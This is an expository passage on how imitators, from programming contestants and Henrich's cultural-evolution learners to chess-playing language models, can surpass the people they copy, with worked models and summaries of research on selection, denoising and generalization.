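Attempts at improvement usually fail in real programming. From 1998 to 2012, the software company MathWorks ran 19 week-long contests on problems too hard to solve exactly in the time available. For most of each contest, anyone could see the score of every earlier entry and build on its code. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) analysed the 47,967 entries.

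Contestants copied heavily. At least half the lines were new in only 3.8% of entries, and half of all entries were nearly identical to the leading program at the time. About 6% of entries took the lead. Still, the best program at the end of a contest scored on average 40 times better than the first one.

The researchers distinguished tweaks, which change the leading program slightly, from leaps, which differ from it a great deal. There were two or three tweaks for every leap among all entries, but 16 for every leap among those that took the lead. A tweak was therefore five to eight times as likely to take the lead. But a successful leap improved the score by 0.0033 on average, on a scale adjusted to make the contests comparable, and a successful tweak by only 0.0003. These figures imply that leaps made up a quarter to a third of attempts, 6% of successes and about 40% of the total improvement.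 The 40% figure is rough because the gains varied enormously.

Copying also combined the work of people who had never collaborated. The average entry contained lines that went back to 49 original entries, although 90% of entries took their code directly from five or fewer. A contestant who copied the leader also inherited ideas that the leader had copied from others.

Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2020) later compared individual contestants from the same contests in *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain*. Contestants who always stayed close to the leading program, or always ignored it, rarely took the lead. The most successful contestants did some of both. Effort may explain part of this, since contestants who took the lead at some point submitted ten times as many entries as the others, which gave them more variety and more chances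 to succeed.

Unlike a language model in pretraining, the contestants had a verifier. They could use the automatic scores to see which program to copy and whether a change had improved it, so as a group they could keep the 6% of entries that were improvements and ignore the rest.

### What the filter does to training text

Much of the text that language models learn from is also a selection of people's better attempts. Mathematicians publish the proof that worked and leave out most of the ones that didn't, and programmers usually fix their code before sharing it. Suppose that one in ten of a programmer's first drafts is correct, and that she publishes only correct programs. A model that imitated her published work perfectly, even on new problems of the same kind, would be right every time. It would be much better than her typical first draft but no better than her finished work. Other text,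 such as arguments on internet forums, is filtered less or not at all.

A filter helps only if it selects for the right thing. Agents in the tournaments chose behaviours by their payoffs, but scientific journals favour positive results, which are not always true. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) compares the share of hypotheses reported as successful with the share that hold up when other researchers repeat the work. In psychology, the figures are about 92% and 36%, a gap of 56 percentage points. Chauhan's rough estimates for other fields are 60 points in drug discovery and 35 in cancer biology, while parts of mathematics may have a much smaller gap.

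Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a comparison that shows the journals' influence more directly. Positive results appeared in 96% of standard psychology papers but only 44% of registered reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the outcome. Lee expects models trained on the scientific literature to overestimate how often experiments succeed, and has proposed, but not yet run, a test of this on completed clinical trials.

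Even a filter that keeps only correct work removes the record of how people found it. A model trained only on finished proofs gets few examples of someone noticing a mistake, going back and trying something else. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (2024) tested whether this matters by training one language model on complete searches, including wrong turns and backtracking, and another on only the best path to each solution. The model trained on complete searches solved substantially more problems.

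*Physics of Language Models* (2024) found a similar effect in grade-school mathematics. On one set of problems, a model trained on error-free solutions was right 78% of the time, and letting it redo a step after an error raised this only to 80%. A model trained on solutions that included mistakes followed by corrections reached 95%. Failures can also be useful without corrections. Lee cites a 2025 study by Toniato and colleagues in which adding failed chemical reactions to a language model's training data improved its predictions. In both experiments, the models improved by imitating a fuller record of what people or programs had tried, without trial and error of their own.

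## Henrich's model: how imperfect copies can raise skill over generations

Refining and copying were both easy in the second tournament. Joseph Henrich, the anthropologist Patel cited on Arctic hunting, had already studied a much harder case, in which nearly every copy is worse than the original. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), he showed that a population can still become more skilled if enough people are learning and the next generation can tell who did best.

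### The model

In a later paper, *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006), Henrich illustrated the idea with an archery school. A grandmaster who scores 150 on a test trains 1,000 novices, who typically end up scoring about 30. The best graduate then becomes grandmaster and trains the next class. Henrich asked readers what would happen to the scores over time, and what would happen if each class had only 10 novices.

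In the general model, N learners all copy the most skilled member of the previous generation. Each learner's skill is a random draw from a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer upper tail. The curve peaks α below the demonstrator's skill, and β sets its width. A skill that is hard to learn has a large α. The width β is large when people who watch the same demonstration form different ideas about it, through mistakes, guesses or experiments.

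Write m for the peak of the curve. The chance that a single copy is no better than some level x is

exp(−e^(−(x − m)/β)).

The chance that all N copies are no better than x is this expression raised to the power N, which equals

exp(−e^(−(x − m − β ln N)/β)).

This is the original curve moved up by β ln N, so the best of N copies also follows a Gumbel distribution, with a higher peak. The mean of a Gumbel distribution is 0.577β above its peak. On average, the best copy therefore differs from the demonstrator by

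−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

The average learner's skill is below the demonstrator's by the same amount in every generation, so the population's average skill also changes at this rate. In the archery school, α is 120 and β is 20, so scores rise by about 30 points per generation with 1,000 novices per class and fall by about 62 with 10.

### Worse copies, better population

The online tutorial *Model 9* simulates Henrich's model, using α = 7 and β = 1 for a fairly easy skill. With these values, the chance that a learner surpasses the demonstrator is 1 − exp(−e⁻⁷), or about one in 1,100.

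| Learners (N) | Expected number of copies better than their model | Chance of at least one | Change in average skill per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 9% | −1.82 |
| 616 | 0.56 | 43% | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 60% | +0.48 |
| 5,000 | 4.56 | 99% | +2.09 |

Setting the rate of change to zero gives the threshold, N = e^(α/β − 0.577), which is about 616 here. At this threshold, most generations contain nobody better than the person they all copied, but skill holds steady because the improvements are larger on average than the setbacks.

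With 1,000 learners, the first generation of copiers is on average 6.4 points worse than its demonstrator, and more than 99.9% of individual copiers are worse. But the next generation copies only the best of them. The average rises by almost half a point per generation, and by the fifteenth generation the average learner is better than the original demonstrator. These learners are no better at learning than the first generation was, but they have a better person to copy.

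The rise in skill depends on learners recognising who is best. If each learner copied a random member of the previous generation, average skill would fall by 6.4 points every generation, however large the population was. In this model the learners select behaviour by choosing whom to copy, whereas in the tournaments the demonstrators selected it by performing only their best.

Learners may see only a person's success, such as how many animals a hunter kills, and not the skills behind it. Henrich shows that selection then acts on each skill according to how much it contributes to success. A skill that makes little difference to the number of kills improves slowly or not at all, because copying errors outweigh the weak selection.

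### Tasmania

Henrich developed the model to explain an archaeological puzzle. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while people on the other side of the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. At the Rocky Cape site, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from 3 to 1 about 7,000 years ago to 15 to 1 about 3,000 years later, and bone tools then disappeared. Over the same period, stone tools became somewhat finer.

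The model can explain both trends even if Tasmanians and mainlanders had equal ability. A harder skill, with α = 9 and β = 1, needs about 4,550 learners to hold steady. If the number of people who can learn from each other falls from 5,000 to 1,000, this skill goes from improving by 0.09 per generation to declining by 1.5. The easier skill in the table keeps improving, but more slowly.

The anthropologist Dwight Read disagreed. In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), he argued that the Tasmanians' tools were sufficient for their needs, and that people are more likely to lose a skill by changing how they get food than by running short of experts.

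The two men also disagreed about the data on hunter-gatherers' tools. In his reply, Henrich counted the parts in each group's most complicated tools, because the model predicts that the hardest skills disappear first. A measure of climate explained half of the variation between groups. It predicted a score of 27.4 for Tasmania, but Tasmania scored 7. Henrich also pointed out that Read had changed only Tasmania's published climate value, from 12.62 to 19.12. This made Tasmania look warmer, and groups in warmer places tend to have simpler tools.

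Henrich was right to object to that change, but his own comparison is not decisive. He introduced this way of counting only in his reply, and the cases are few. The Tiwi, on islands off northern Australia, had little outside contact and also scored 6, well below the predicted 14.6. But the Andaman Islanders scored well above their prediction, and Henrich had only hints that they had been in contact with mainland Asia.

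Read and Andersson (2020) argue in *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* that hunter-gatherers' tools become more complex where food is riskier to obtain and people move less, not where populations are larger. They add that a population of 500 already has about ten people in the top 2% for any skill, so it can hardly lack experts. This doesn't answer Henrich's argument, because ten people can be in the top 2% of their own generation and still all be less skilled than the best person in the previous one.

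### Two disputed assumptions

In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), the philosopher Krist Vaesen tested how much the result depends on the Gumbel distribution and on everyone copying the best person. When he replaced the Gumbel distribution with a normal one, larger populations could still sustain harder skills, although population size mattered somewhat less.

The threshold is much more sensitive to the assumed distribution. If copies of the easier skill had the same average and variance but followed a normal distribution, the population would need about 2.3 million learners to keep its skill level steady instead of 616, because a normal distribution produces far fewer exceptional copies. Henrich defends the Gumbel distribution by arguing that it emerges when one repeatedly takes the highest of many draws. That describes the best copy in each generation, but his formula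 also requires ordinary copies to follow the distribution, and Vaesen considers this an open empirical question. The claim that more learners help is therefore much safer than any particular threshold.

Henrich agrees that it is unrealistic to assume everyone finds and copies the best person. He says this assumption makes skill loss less likely, so a population that loses skills under it would lose them faster if people chose less well. Vaesen accepts this as a defence of Henrich's explanation of loss, but points out that it fails for explanations of gain, where copying the best is the most favourable assumption. In a related model, Vaesen found that population size made almost no difference when learners chose demonstrators at random, and none when they preferred typical ones. His objection applies to the claim that copiers can overtake their demonstrators, because that is a claim about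 gain.

The argument resumed in 2016, when Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, cited studies of small-scale societies in which people learn most skills from their parents. They also noted that a population that loses its best performers could compensate by practising more. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016) that children first learn from their parents but later learn from more successful people, especially in skills where people differ a lot. They cited laboratory experiments in which larger or better-connected groups built up more skill. They also argued that studies finding no effect of population size had often used census figures, when the relevant number is how many people share information.

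Henrich's original paper includes a version in which only a share p of learners copy the best person and the rest copy their parents. According to his formula, this multiplies the rate of change by p and leaves the population threshold unchanged. But the formula assumes that children who copy their parents lose no skill on average. If they lose as much as everyone else, only the share p has a realistic chance of improving on the best person, and the threshold rises to roughly 616/p, or about 1,230 if half of learners copy the best person and 6,160 if a tenth do. So a population can improve even if most people learn from their parents, but it needs to be larger. Both sides agree that this process produces no improvement if nobody prefers better demonstrators.

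### When more skill makes copying harder

In Henrich's formula, a skill that is improving will keep improving forever. Mesoudi (2011) argues in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* that it cannot, because each generation has more to learn than the one before. British students learn mathematics in roughly the order people discovered it, and even master's students learn nothing discovered after about 1900. Mesoudi also cites Jones's analysis of Nobel prizewinners and notable inventors. The age at which they were most likely to make a major contribution rose from about 32 in 1900 to 38 in 2000, mainly because they spent longer in training.

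Mesoudi therefore makes the loss from copying proportional to the skill that the population already has. If z is average skill, the change per generation becomes

−αz + β(0.577 + ln N).

Skill stops rising when this is zero, which gives a ceiling of

z = β(0.577 + ln N)/α.

With Mesoudi's values of α = 0.2 and β = 0.05, the ceiling is 1.30 for 100 learners, 1.87 for 1,000 and 2.45 for 10,000. A population below its ceiling closes a fifth of the remaining gap each generation. Halving α, which makes the skill easier to copy, doubles the ceiling, while doubling the number of learners from 1,000 to 2,000 raises it by only 9%.

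Mesoudi's second model treats knowledge as a series of steps that people must learn in order. In one setting, each learner has 1,000 units of effort for a lifetime and uses 5 to copy each known step and 10 for each attempt to discover a new one. Copying 200 steps takes all 1,000 units, so no population can get past 200 steps, however large it is. He also let the effort needed for copying and discovery fall as knowledge grew, as it might with the invention of printing or better instruments. Knowledge then grew rapidly even where learning had started out prohibitively hard.

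What people copy also matters in this model. Learners who copied the best available version of each step, whoever had it, became more skilled than learners who copied everything from the most successful person, including that person's weaker ideas. This resembles the difference between Cunningham's super-strong and strong standards.

### What the quantities mean for machines

When a model learns from people or from another model, α corresponds to how far a typical imitation falls short of the original. β corresponds to how much the attempts differ, which depends partly on the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable output. N is the number of attempts someone compares before choosing what the next learner will copy. A large collection of training text doesn't amount to a large N, because pretraining involves no comparison of the texts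 for quality, although their writers may already have done some.

Henrich's learners copy imperfectly, but anyone who has the file containing a trained network can duplicate it exactly, which makes both α and β zero. Exact copying preserves a skill without improving it, but it removes the need for a minimum population. Henrich's population of 100 declines because each generation has to copy someone from the generation just before it, even if everyone in that generation is worse than their predecessors. If the best performer of all time remained available to copy, average skill would rise by 0.09 per generation instead of falling by 1.82. Similarly, the leading program in the programming contests stayed on display until someone beat it. Keeping the leader available works only if the scores are reliable, because a program that reached the top by luck would stay there too.

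Under the formula, making more attempts has diminishing returns. Going from 1,000 attempts to a million adds 6.9β to the expected result, and reaching a billion adds only another 6.9β. Developers can use this kind of selection to retrain a model on its own best outputs.

### How copying errors accumulate

In machine learning, α can grow with the length of a task. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell explained why in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). A system that learns to drive from careful drivers sees few examples of a car about to leave the road. If a small mistake takes it to the edge, it is therefore more likely to make another, which takes it even further from anything it has seen.

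Suppose that the system has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each step while it is in familiar situations. If it always recovers immediately, it averages 0.1 mistakes in a task of 100 steps and 0.2 in a task of 200. If it never recovers, and gets every later step wrong, it averages 4.9 and 18.8, so doubling the length of the task almost quadruples the number of mistakes. Ross and Bagnell proved that in the worst case the added error can grow with the square of the task's length, up to a limit of εT², where ε is the chance of a mistake per step and T is the number of steps.

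One remedy is to show the learner how to recover. In DAgger, a method that Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, the learner attempts the task, and the demonstrator then says what she would have done in the situations it reached. Text that includes mistakes and corrections may also help language models by showing them how to recover, as in the experiments with complete searches and corrected mathematics solutions.

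Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra revised this picture in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). They studied imitators trained with the same measure of error as language models in pretraining, and measured how far the imitator's whole sequence of actions departs from the demonstrator's instead of counting mistakes step by step. If the imitator uses the same network at every step and the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, the chance of departing from the demonstrator anywhere in the sequence need not grow with the sequence's length. Longer demonstrations create more opportunities for mistakes but also contain more examples to learn from, and the two effects can cancel out.

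Imitation therefore does not always lead to the squared penalty, although Foster and his colleagues still assume that the possible ways of behaving do not become harder to learn as the task gets longer. Both papers are about how closely an imitator can approach its demonstrator, or how small α can be. Improvement in Henrich's model also requires some variation and a way to choose the better results.

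### Guided variation

In Henrich's model, learners deviate from their demonstrator at random and usually for the worse, whereas real people often have some idea of what might work. *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution* (2025) reports a simulation and an experiment with 1,243 people that tested how much this knowledge matters. The participants combined items to make new ones, and some could use what they already knew about the items and their functions. Those who couldn't did no better than chance, even when they could learn from others. In both the simulation and the experiment, prior knowledge and social learning helped more together than either did alone.

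In Henrich's model, better guesses would move the whole distribution of copies upwards. If they reduced α from 7 to 5, the share of copies better than the original would rise from one in 1,100 to one in 150, and the threshold would fall from 616 learners to 83. Knowledge can therefore partly substitute for a larger population. Pretraining gives language models a lot of information about which things go together and what they are for, so their attempts at something new should also be much better than random changes. They still need a verifier to tell which attempts succeeded.

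### Accumulation among artificial agents

Jonathan Cook and colleagues tested the whole process in *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024). They used reinforcement learning to train agents on tasks such as visiting a set of goals in the right order, without telling them the order. An agent could watch a member of the previous generation but earned rewards only for doing the task, not for copying, so it had to learn when watching was useful and when to try something else.

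The researchers studied two kinds of generation. In one, the agents' networks stayed fixed, and each new generation picked up information during a single episode by watching its predecessor and exploring for itself. In the other, each generation was a newly trained network that could watch the previous one during training. In both cases, skill accumulated over generations when the training balanced learning from others with independent learning. The accumulating agents also did better than agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime.

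That last comparison matters because a series of generations gets more practice than a single agent, so we would expect it to do better for that reason alone. With total experience held equal, the advantage must have come from dividing that experience between generations that could learn from each other. The agents surpassed their demonstrators, but not by imitation alone, since every generation also learned from its own rewards. Because they could watch a predecessor, they didn't have to rediscover everything and could use more of their own trial and error on problems the predecessor hadn't solved.

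## Chess models trained on weak players' games

Cook and colleagues' agents surpassed their predecessors with the help of rewards. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, used no rewards. They trained three networks only to predict the moves of weak chess players, and two of the three played better than anyone whose games they had learned from. This is the clearest demonstration so far that imitation can exceed its demonstrators without any trial and error. They also prove that an exact imitator could not have done this, so the improvement must come from how the networks chose their moves.

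### Why an exact copy earns only the average

Zhang and colleagues call every demonstrator an expert, however weak. A reward measures how good an answer is, such as the chance of winning after a given move. A model achieves "transcendence" if its average reward, R, is higher than that of the best single expert:

R(model) > maxᵢ R(expert i).

This is Cunningham's strong standard, but measured by reward instead of error. The paper's first proposition is that a perfect imitator never meets this standard if every expert is equally likely to have answered each question. The proof has three steps.

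1. With unlimited data, training makes the model match the mixture of experts exactly. If three players choose a certain move 60%, 30% and 0% of the time, the model chooses it 30% of the time.
2. The model therefore plays as if it picked one of the three players at random before each move and copied her. Its average reward is the average of theirs. If they earn 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, it earns 0.45.
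3. An average cannot be higher than the largest number in it, which here is 0.50.

### A vote among the players

The proof applies to a model that picks each move as often as its demonstrators did. Developers can change these frequencies after training by lowering the sampling temperature, τ. The program raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while near zero the model almost always picks the most probable move.

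Suppose each player finds the best move 40% of the time, and the other 60% is spread evenly over six worse moves. A model that copies the players exactly also finds the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the model squares the probabilities, which gives 0.16 for the best move and 0.01 for each of the others. These add up to 0.22, so the model plays the best move 0.16/0.22, or 73%, of the time. At a temperature near zero, it plays the best move almost 100% of the time, although no player does better than 40%.

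Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote, but the best move only needs more votes than any other move, so 40% is enough when the errors are scattered. They prove that a low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when playing the winner of this vote outperforms the best expert.

The vote works even when the model imitates only one player. If she usually finds the best move but sometimes plays at random, she will lose, on average, to a model that always plays her most common move. The vote also works when each player understands only a small share of positions. Suppose each of ten players always finds the best move in a different tenth of all positions and chooses at random among 30 moves in the rest. Each finds the best move 13% of the time. In any position, the one player who understands it gives her whole vote to the best move, while the other nine spread theirs evenly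 over all 30. The best move gets 13% of the vote and every other move gets 3%, so a model at low temperature always plays the best move.

### The experiment with rating caps

The chess site Lichess gives players ratings that predict their results. A player rated 500 points above her opponent should score about 95%, counting a draw as half a win. Zhang and colleagues made three training sets from about a billion Lichess games, leaving out players rated above 1000 in the first, 1300 in the second and 1500 in the third. They trained a 50-million-parameter network on each set and called the networks ChessFormers.

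A ChessFormer reads a game as text and predicts it character by character. It is not given the board, the rules or any ratings. The result appears in the text only after the last move, so the network cannot use it to choose moves. The researchers tested each network in 100 games against each of three weakened versions of Stockfish, a leading chess program, whose Lichess ratings they had estimated beforehand. A network that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

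At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500. At a temperature of 1 they did not exceed their caps, as the proof predicts. The networks never run out of time, while online players often have only seconds left, but this advantage cannot explain the result on its own because the networks had it at every temperature.

To see where the improvement came from, the researchers analysed 100 games played by the network with the 1000 cap. For each move it played at low temperature, they sampled 100 moves it might have played at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each.

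| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of winning | 37.8% | 39.95% |
| Plays Stockfish's first choice | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| Plays one of Stockfish's top three | 44.0% | 54.3% |
| Plays one of Stockfish's top five | 56.3% | 66.9% |

The average gain was 2.15 percentage points per move, concentrated in a few positions, some of which gained more than 5 points. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious mistake, and a vote removes that mistake if most of the players would have avoided it.

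The network still missed Stockfish's first choice seven times in ten. Some of the moves it played instead were probably almost as good, but real players' votes clearly find the best move much less often than in the 40% example. The network improved mainly by playing ordinary moves more consistently. In some of the positions where it missed the best move, at least one player rated below 1000 would surely have found something better, so the network is very unlikely to meet Cunningham's super-strong standard. Zhang and colleagues say their result is no evidence that a model can produce "novel solutions that a human expert would be incapable of devising".

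### Why the third network failed

The network trained on players up to 1500 did not exceed its cap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its demonstrators were not diverse enough. In their view, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. They measured how widely players' choices varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of games, and found the most variation in the set capped at 1000 and the least in the set capped at 1500.

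This fits their explanation but supports it only weakly. Few positions outside the opening and the endgame occur that often, and the measure counts disagreement between two good moves as well as between good and bad ones. With only three networks, many other things could also explain the pattern. The researchers did vary diversity directly in an artificial classification task, where a model beat its five demonstrators when their errors differed a lot and the temperature was low.

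A later test suggests that the ChessFormer with the 1500 cap was limited more by its training data than by its size. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) played 1,000 games between Stockfish and each of several public chess models, always choosing the model's most probable legal move. The ChessFormer was rated 1733, while Chess-GPT, a model of the same size whose developer set no rating limit on its training games, was rated 1873. These ratings are on Stockfish's own scale and are not comparable with Lichess ratings, so 1733 does not mean that the ChessFormer beat its cap.

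Badanin also tried to imitate much stronger players. He trained a larger model on games by players rated at least 1800, then on games by players rated at least 2200, and finally trained separate copies on individual grandmasters' games. The copy trained on Magnus Carlsen's games had a rating of 1903, which corresponds to scoring about 36% against Stockfish limited to a rating of 2000. Carlsen would beat such an opponent almost every time. The copy trained on Hikaru Nakamura's games came closest to imitating its player and also lost the most strength.

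In Henrich's terms, the loss from copying, α, is much larger when a network copies a grandmaster than when it copies a beginner, probably in part because strong players calculate many moves ahead, while these networks choose a move without search. A vote can remove mistakes that demonstrators make inconsistently, but it cannot add skill that the network never learned.

### Voting on positions nobody has seen

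After about move 15, almost every chess position is new, so the network has no recorded moves to copy and must use similar games to estimate what players would do. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested how far this ability extends by training a network to imitate Stockfish's moves after removing certain unusual positions from the data, such as those with three white queens.

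The network's knowledge of the rules carried over to the unusual positions better than its ability to play well. In ordinary positions it had not seen, it always made a legal move and matched Stockfish's first choice 56% of the time. In the unusual positions, it made a legal move about 97% of the time but matched Stockfish only about 30% of the time. Part of this drop may reflect positions with several equally good moves, because accuracy fell only from 71% to 68% on unusual puzzles with one good move. On extreme boards with up to 15 white knights, the network matched Stockfish just 2% of the time.

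### When players share a mistake

Voting can also make a model worse than its demonstrators. Suppose 40% of players find the best move, 45% fall into the same trap, and the other 15% split evenly among five other moves. The table compares this with the earlier example.

| Temperature | Best move chosen, scattered errors | Best move chosen, shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 44% |
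| 0.25 | 98% | 38% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 24% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature slightly helps even when the players share an error, because it removes the rare mistakes first. As the temperature falls further, the model makes the shared error more often, and near zero it does so every time.

There are many such positions in real chess. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a network that predicts what a player with a given rating would do. They collected more than a million positions in which its top prediction is a blunder for the weakest players and the best move for stronger players. If these predictions are accurate, a vote among the weakest players would choose the blunder. They selected the positions for this property, so the number does not show how common such positions are.

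They then checked whether the network still detects the danger when it imitates a weak player. Simple classifiers could read 172 facts about the board, such as which pieces were under threat, from the network's internal activity with about 96% accuracy, whatever rating the network was imitating. This supports Byrnes's point that a model that has learned to predict a blunder will, by default, play it.

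Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the network's last layer to choose the best move in these positions. When the network was set to imitate players rated below 1200, its accuracy on new positions rose from 14% to 83%. So the network already contained most of the information needed for better play. But Maia-2 had also learned from strong players, and the retraining used correct moves as targets. A network trained only on weak players might not contain the same information, and imitation alone would not identify the correct moves.

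### When experts write about what they know

Shared mistakes are common outside chess too, because people who know little about a subject often have the same misconceptions. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes three ways in which an imitator can exceed its demonstrators. Denoising is the vote described above, selection means giving the answer of whoever knows the subject, and generalization means combining what different people know. These correspond closely to the first three of Cunningham's five mechanisms.

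| Abreu and colleagues | Cunningham | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Noise | Errors that differ from person to person, and a low temperature |
| Selection | Specialization | People who write mostly about what they know |
| Generalization | Interpolation | Knowledge that fits together, and a model that has learned to combine it |

Under selection, experts need not be equally likely to have answered each question, so the first proposition no longer applies. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of medical questions correctly, and a doctor does the reverse. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, each is right 60% of the time. If they write equally often about both subjects, an exact copy is also right 60% of the time. But if each writes 90% of the text on her own subject, the copy is right 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84% of the time, so it beats both of them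 without any change in temperature. If each wrote only 10% of the text on her own subject, the copy would be right just 36% of the time.

For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that transcendence requires

E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0.

Here r is an expert's expected reward on a question, g is the chance that she is the one who wrote about it, and E is the average over all questions. The better expert on a question must tend to be the one who writes about it. In the example, the value is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for both subjects. It falls to zero when both experts write equally about everything.

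This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because each expert also has to be better than the other at something. For example, if one expert is always right, the other is right half the time, and the better one writes 60% of the text on every subject, the value is positive, at 0.1, but an exact copy is right only 80% of the time, which is worse than the better expert.

Selection can also correct a vote when most people share a misconception. Suppose that one lawyer knows the answer to a legal question and nine other people believe the same wrong answer. If each writes about it once, a model at low temperature repeats the wrong answer, but if the lawyer writes about it ten times and the others once each, the model gives her answer because hers is the most common.

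In Cunningham's example of the three unknown quantities, a machine combines two people's observations to work out that w₁ − w₂ − w₃ = 2. This result also depends on both people writing down only what they know. Suppose they also write down their best guess at every other combination. The first knows that the three quantities add up to 8 and that w₂ is 2, so she guesses 3 for each of the others. The second knows that w₃ is 1 and guesses 3.5 for each of the others. Cunningham conjectures that the machine would then learn the average of their beliefs. If so, its answer would change from 2 to −1.5, and it would get 2.5 for the combination that the first person observed to be 4.

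### An invented world of facts

Abreu and colleagues tested all three mechanisms on facts that no model could have already learned. They took a network of about 54,500 real facts, such as where people died or who governs a place, and replaced every name with an invented one. Each simulated expert had true beliefs about some of these facts and false beliefs about the rest. The researchers trained existing language models on short paragraphs that the simulated experts wrote about the people and places.

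In the denoising test, 100 experts each knew a random 20% of the facts. The trained model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but only about 20% at temperature 1. About 20 experts give the right answer to a typical question, while the other 80 mostly give different wrong ones. The number of experts matters because, with only five, none would know the answer to about a third of the questions.

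To test selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 subjects and gave each expert more accurate knowledge of some than of others. They also varied how strictly the experts kept to what they knew. In the least selective setting, an expert writing about a person or place always included relevant facts from subjects she knew completely, and 20% of the time included those from subjects she knew nothing about. The model's accuracy rose as experts became more selective. With enough experts, it was almost perfect even when each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

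However, the test is less realistic than the situation that motivated it. The simulation seems to have drawn each expert's errors separately, so the experts still did not tend to make the same mistakes. It shows that models benefit when people write about what they know, but not how much this helps when most people share a misconception.

There is some evidence for selection in chess. In *Mixture of Masters* (2026), Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues trained copies of Chess-GPT on the games of individual grandmasters. They then joined the five strongest copies into one model, with a component that learned which two to rely on as the game went on. Against the weakest version of Stockfish, the combined model scored 15 percentage points higher than the original Chess-GPT, while the best single imitator scored 11.5 points higher. A model made by averaging the imitators' parameters was up to 3 points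 weaker than the combined one. Combined models also did worse when their parts were trained on random mixtures of the same games, so training each part on one player's games helped.

The combined model surpassed other imitators but not the grandmasters. It scored about 69% against the weakest Stockfish, and probably lost some games through illegal moves, since a single illegal move forfeited the game. Frisoni and colleagues also built imitators on the three ChessFormers. These got somewhat better as the rating cap rose, but the imitators built on Chess-GPT were much stronger.

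### Questions that no single expert could answer

Denoising and selection both work only if someone has already given the right answer. To test generalization, Abreu and colleagues asked two-step questions, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film had received. One expert knew who wrote the film and another knew about the award, but nobody knew both. The training text included 80,000 two-step facts that a single expert knew in full, so that the model could learn what such questions look like.

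The model answered almost all one-step questions correctly but only 34% of the two-step ones. Always giving the most common answer of the right type, such as the most frequent award, would have scored 20%. Adding paragraphs that stated the same facts in different words raised the two-step score to 37%. When the model could first write down the intermediate answer, here the screenwriter's name, it got more than 60% right.

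Abreu and colleagues expect a model to learn to combine facts when this is simpler than memorizing the combinations. Storing 80,000 two-step answers separately takes more entries than storing 54,500 facts and looking up two of them in turn. A learner that always found the simplest solution might have answered nearly every question. The researchers' model improved steadily as they added two-step examples, but they ran out of examples that a single expert could have written.

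Writing down the intermediate answer helps because it splits a question that no demonstrator could answer into two questions, each of which some demonstrator could. This makes the problem one of selection, which the models handled much better. Either way, the model answered questions that were beyond all its demonstrators, so it met Cunningham's super-strong standard on these questions by imitation alone.

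Clear cases are harder to find in ordinary language. Cunningham suggests translation between two languages when no one person speaks both, but he knew of no test. He also cites GPT-3, an early large language model, which answered questions in Catalan fairly well although only 0.02% of its training text was in Catalan. He infers that it could give answers that no Catalan speaker knew. A more cautious interpretation is that it combined its Catalan with facts from training text in other languages, which Catalan speakers may have read too.

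The two-step answers were new to every expert, but they followed from facts the experts had already written down. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover what they call "skill discovery". A model that only combines its demonstrators' knowledge could not find out who wrote a film if none of the demonstrators knew.

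## Learners with better prior knowledge than their teachers

A written record can contain patterns that its writer did not recognize. Tycho Brahe, a Danish astronomer of the late 1500s, spent years measuring the positions of the planets but did not find the laws of their motion. Johannes Kepler later used the measurements to show that planets move in ellipses. A machine that started with better assumptions than Brahe's might also find the pattern in his notebooks.

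### Predicting what Brahe would write

In *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI trained on texts from before 1602 that must predict each new entry in Brahe's journal. Seen from Earth, Mars usually drifts in one direction against the stars but occasionally moves backwards for a while. An AI that could work out when this would happen would predict the journal better, so training would strengthen whatever parts of the network did the working out, even though Brahe himself could not have done it.

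Suppose the astronomy of the time narrows Brahe's next entry to 16 equally likely values. A model that knows only this astronomy has an error of ln 16 (about 2.77), while a model with a better theory that narrows the entry to two values has an error of ln 2 (about 0.69). Training rewards the better theory because the position of Mars determined what Brahe wrote. In the Canberra example, training penalized a model for being more accurate than the people it imitated, because people who write that Sydney is the capital are reporting a belief.

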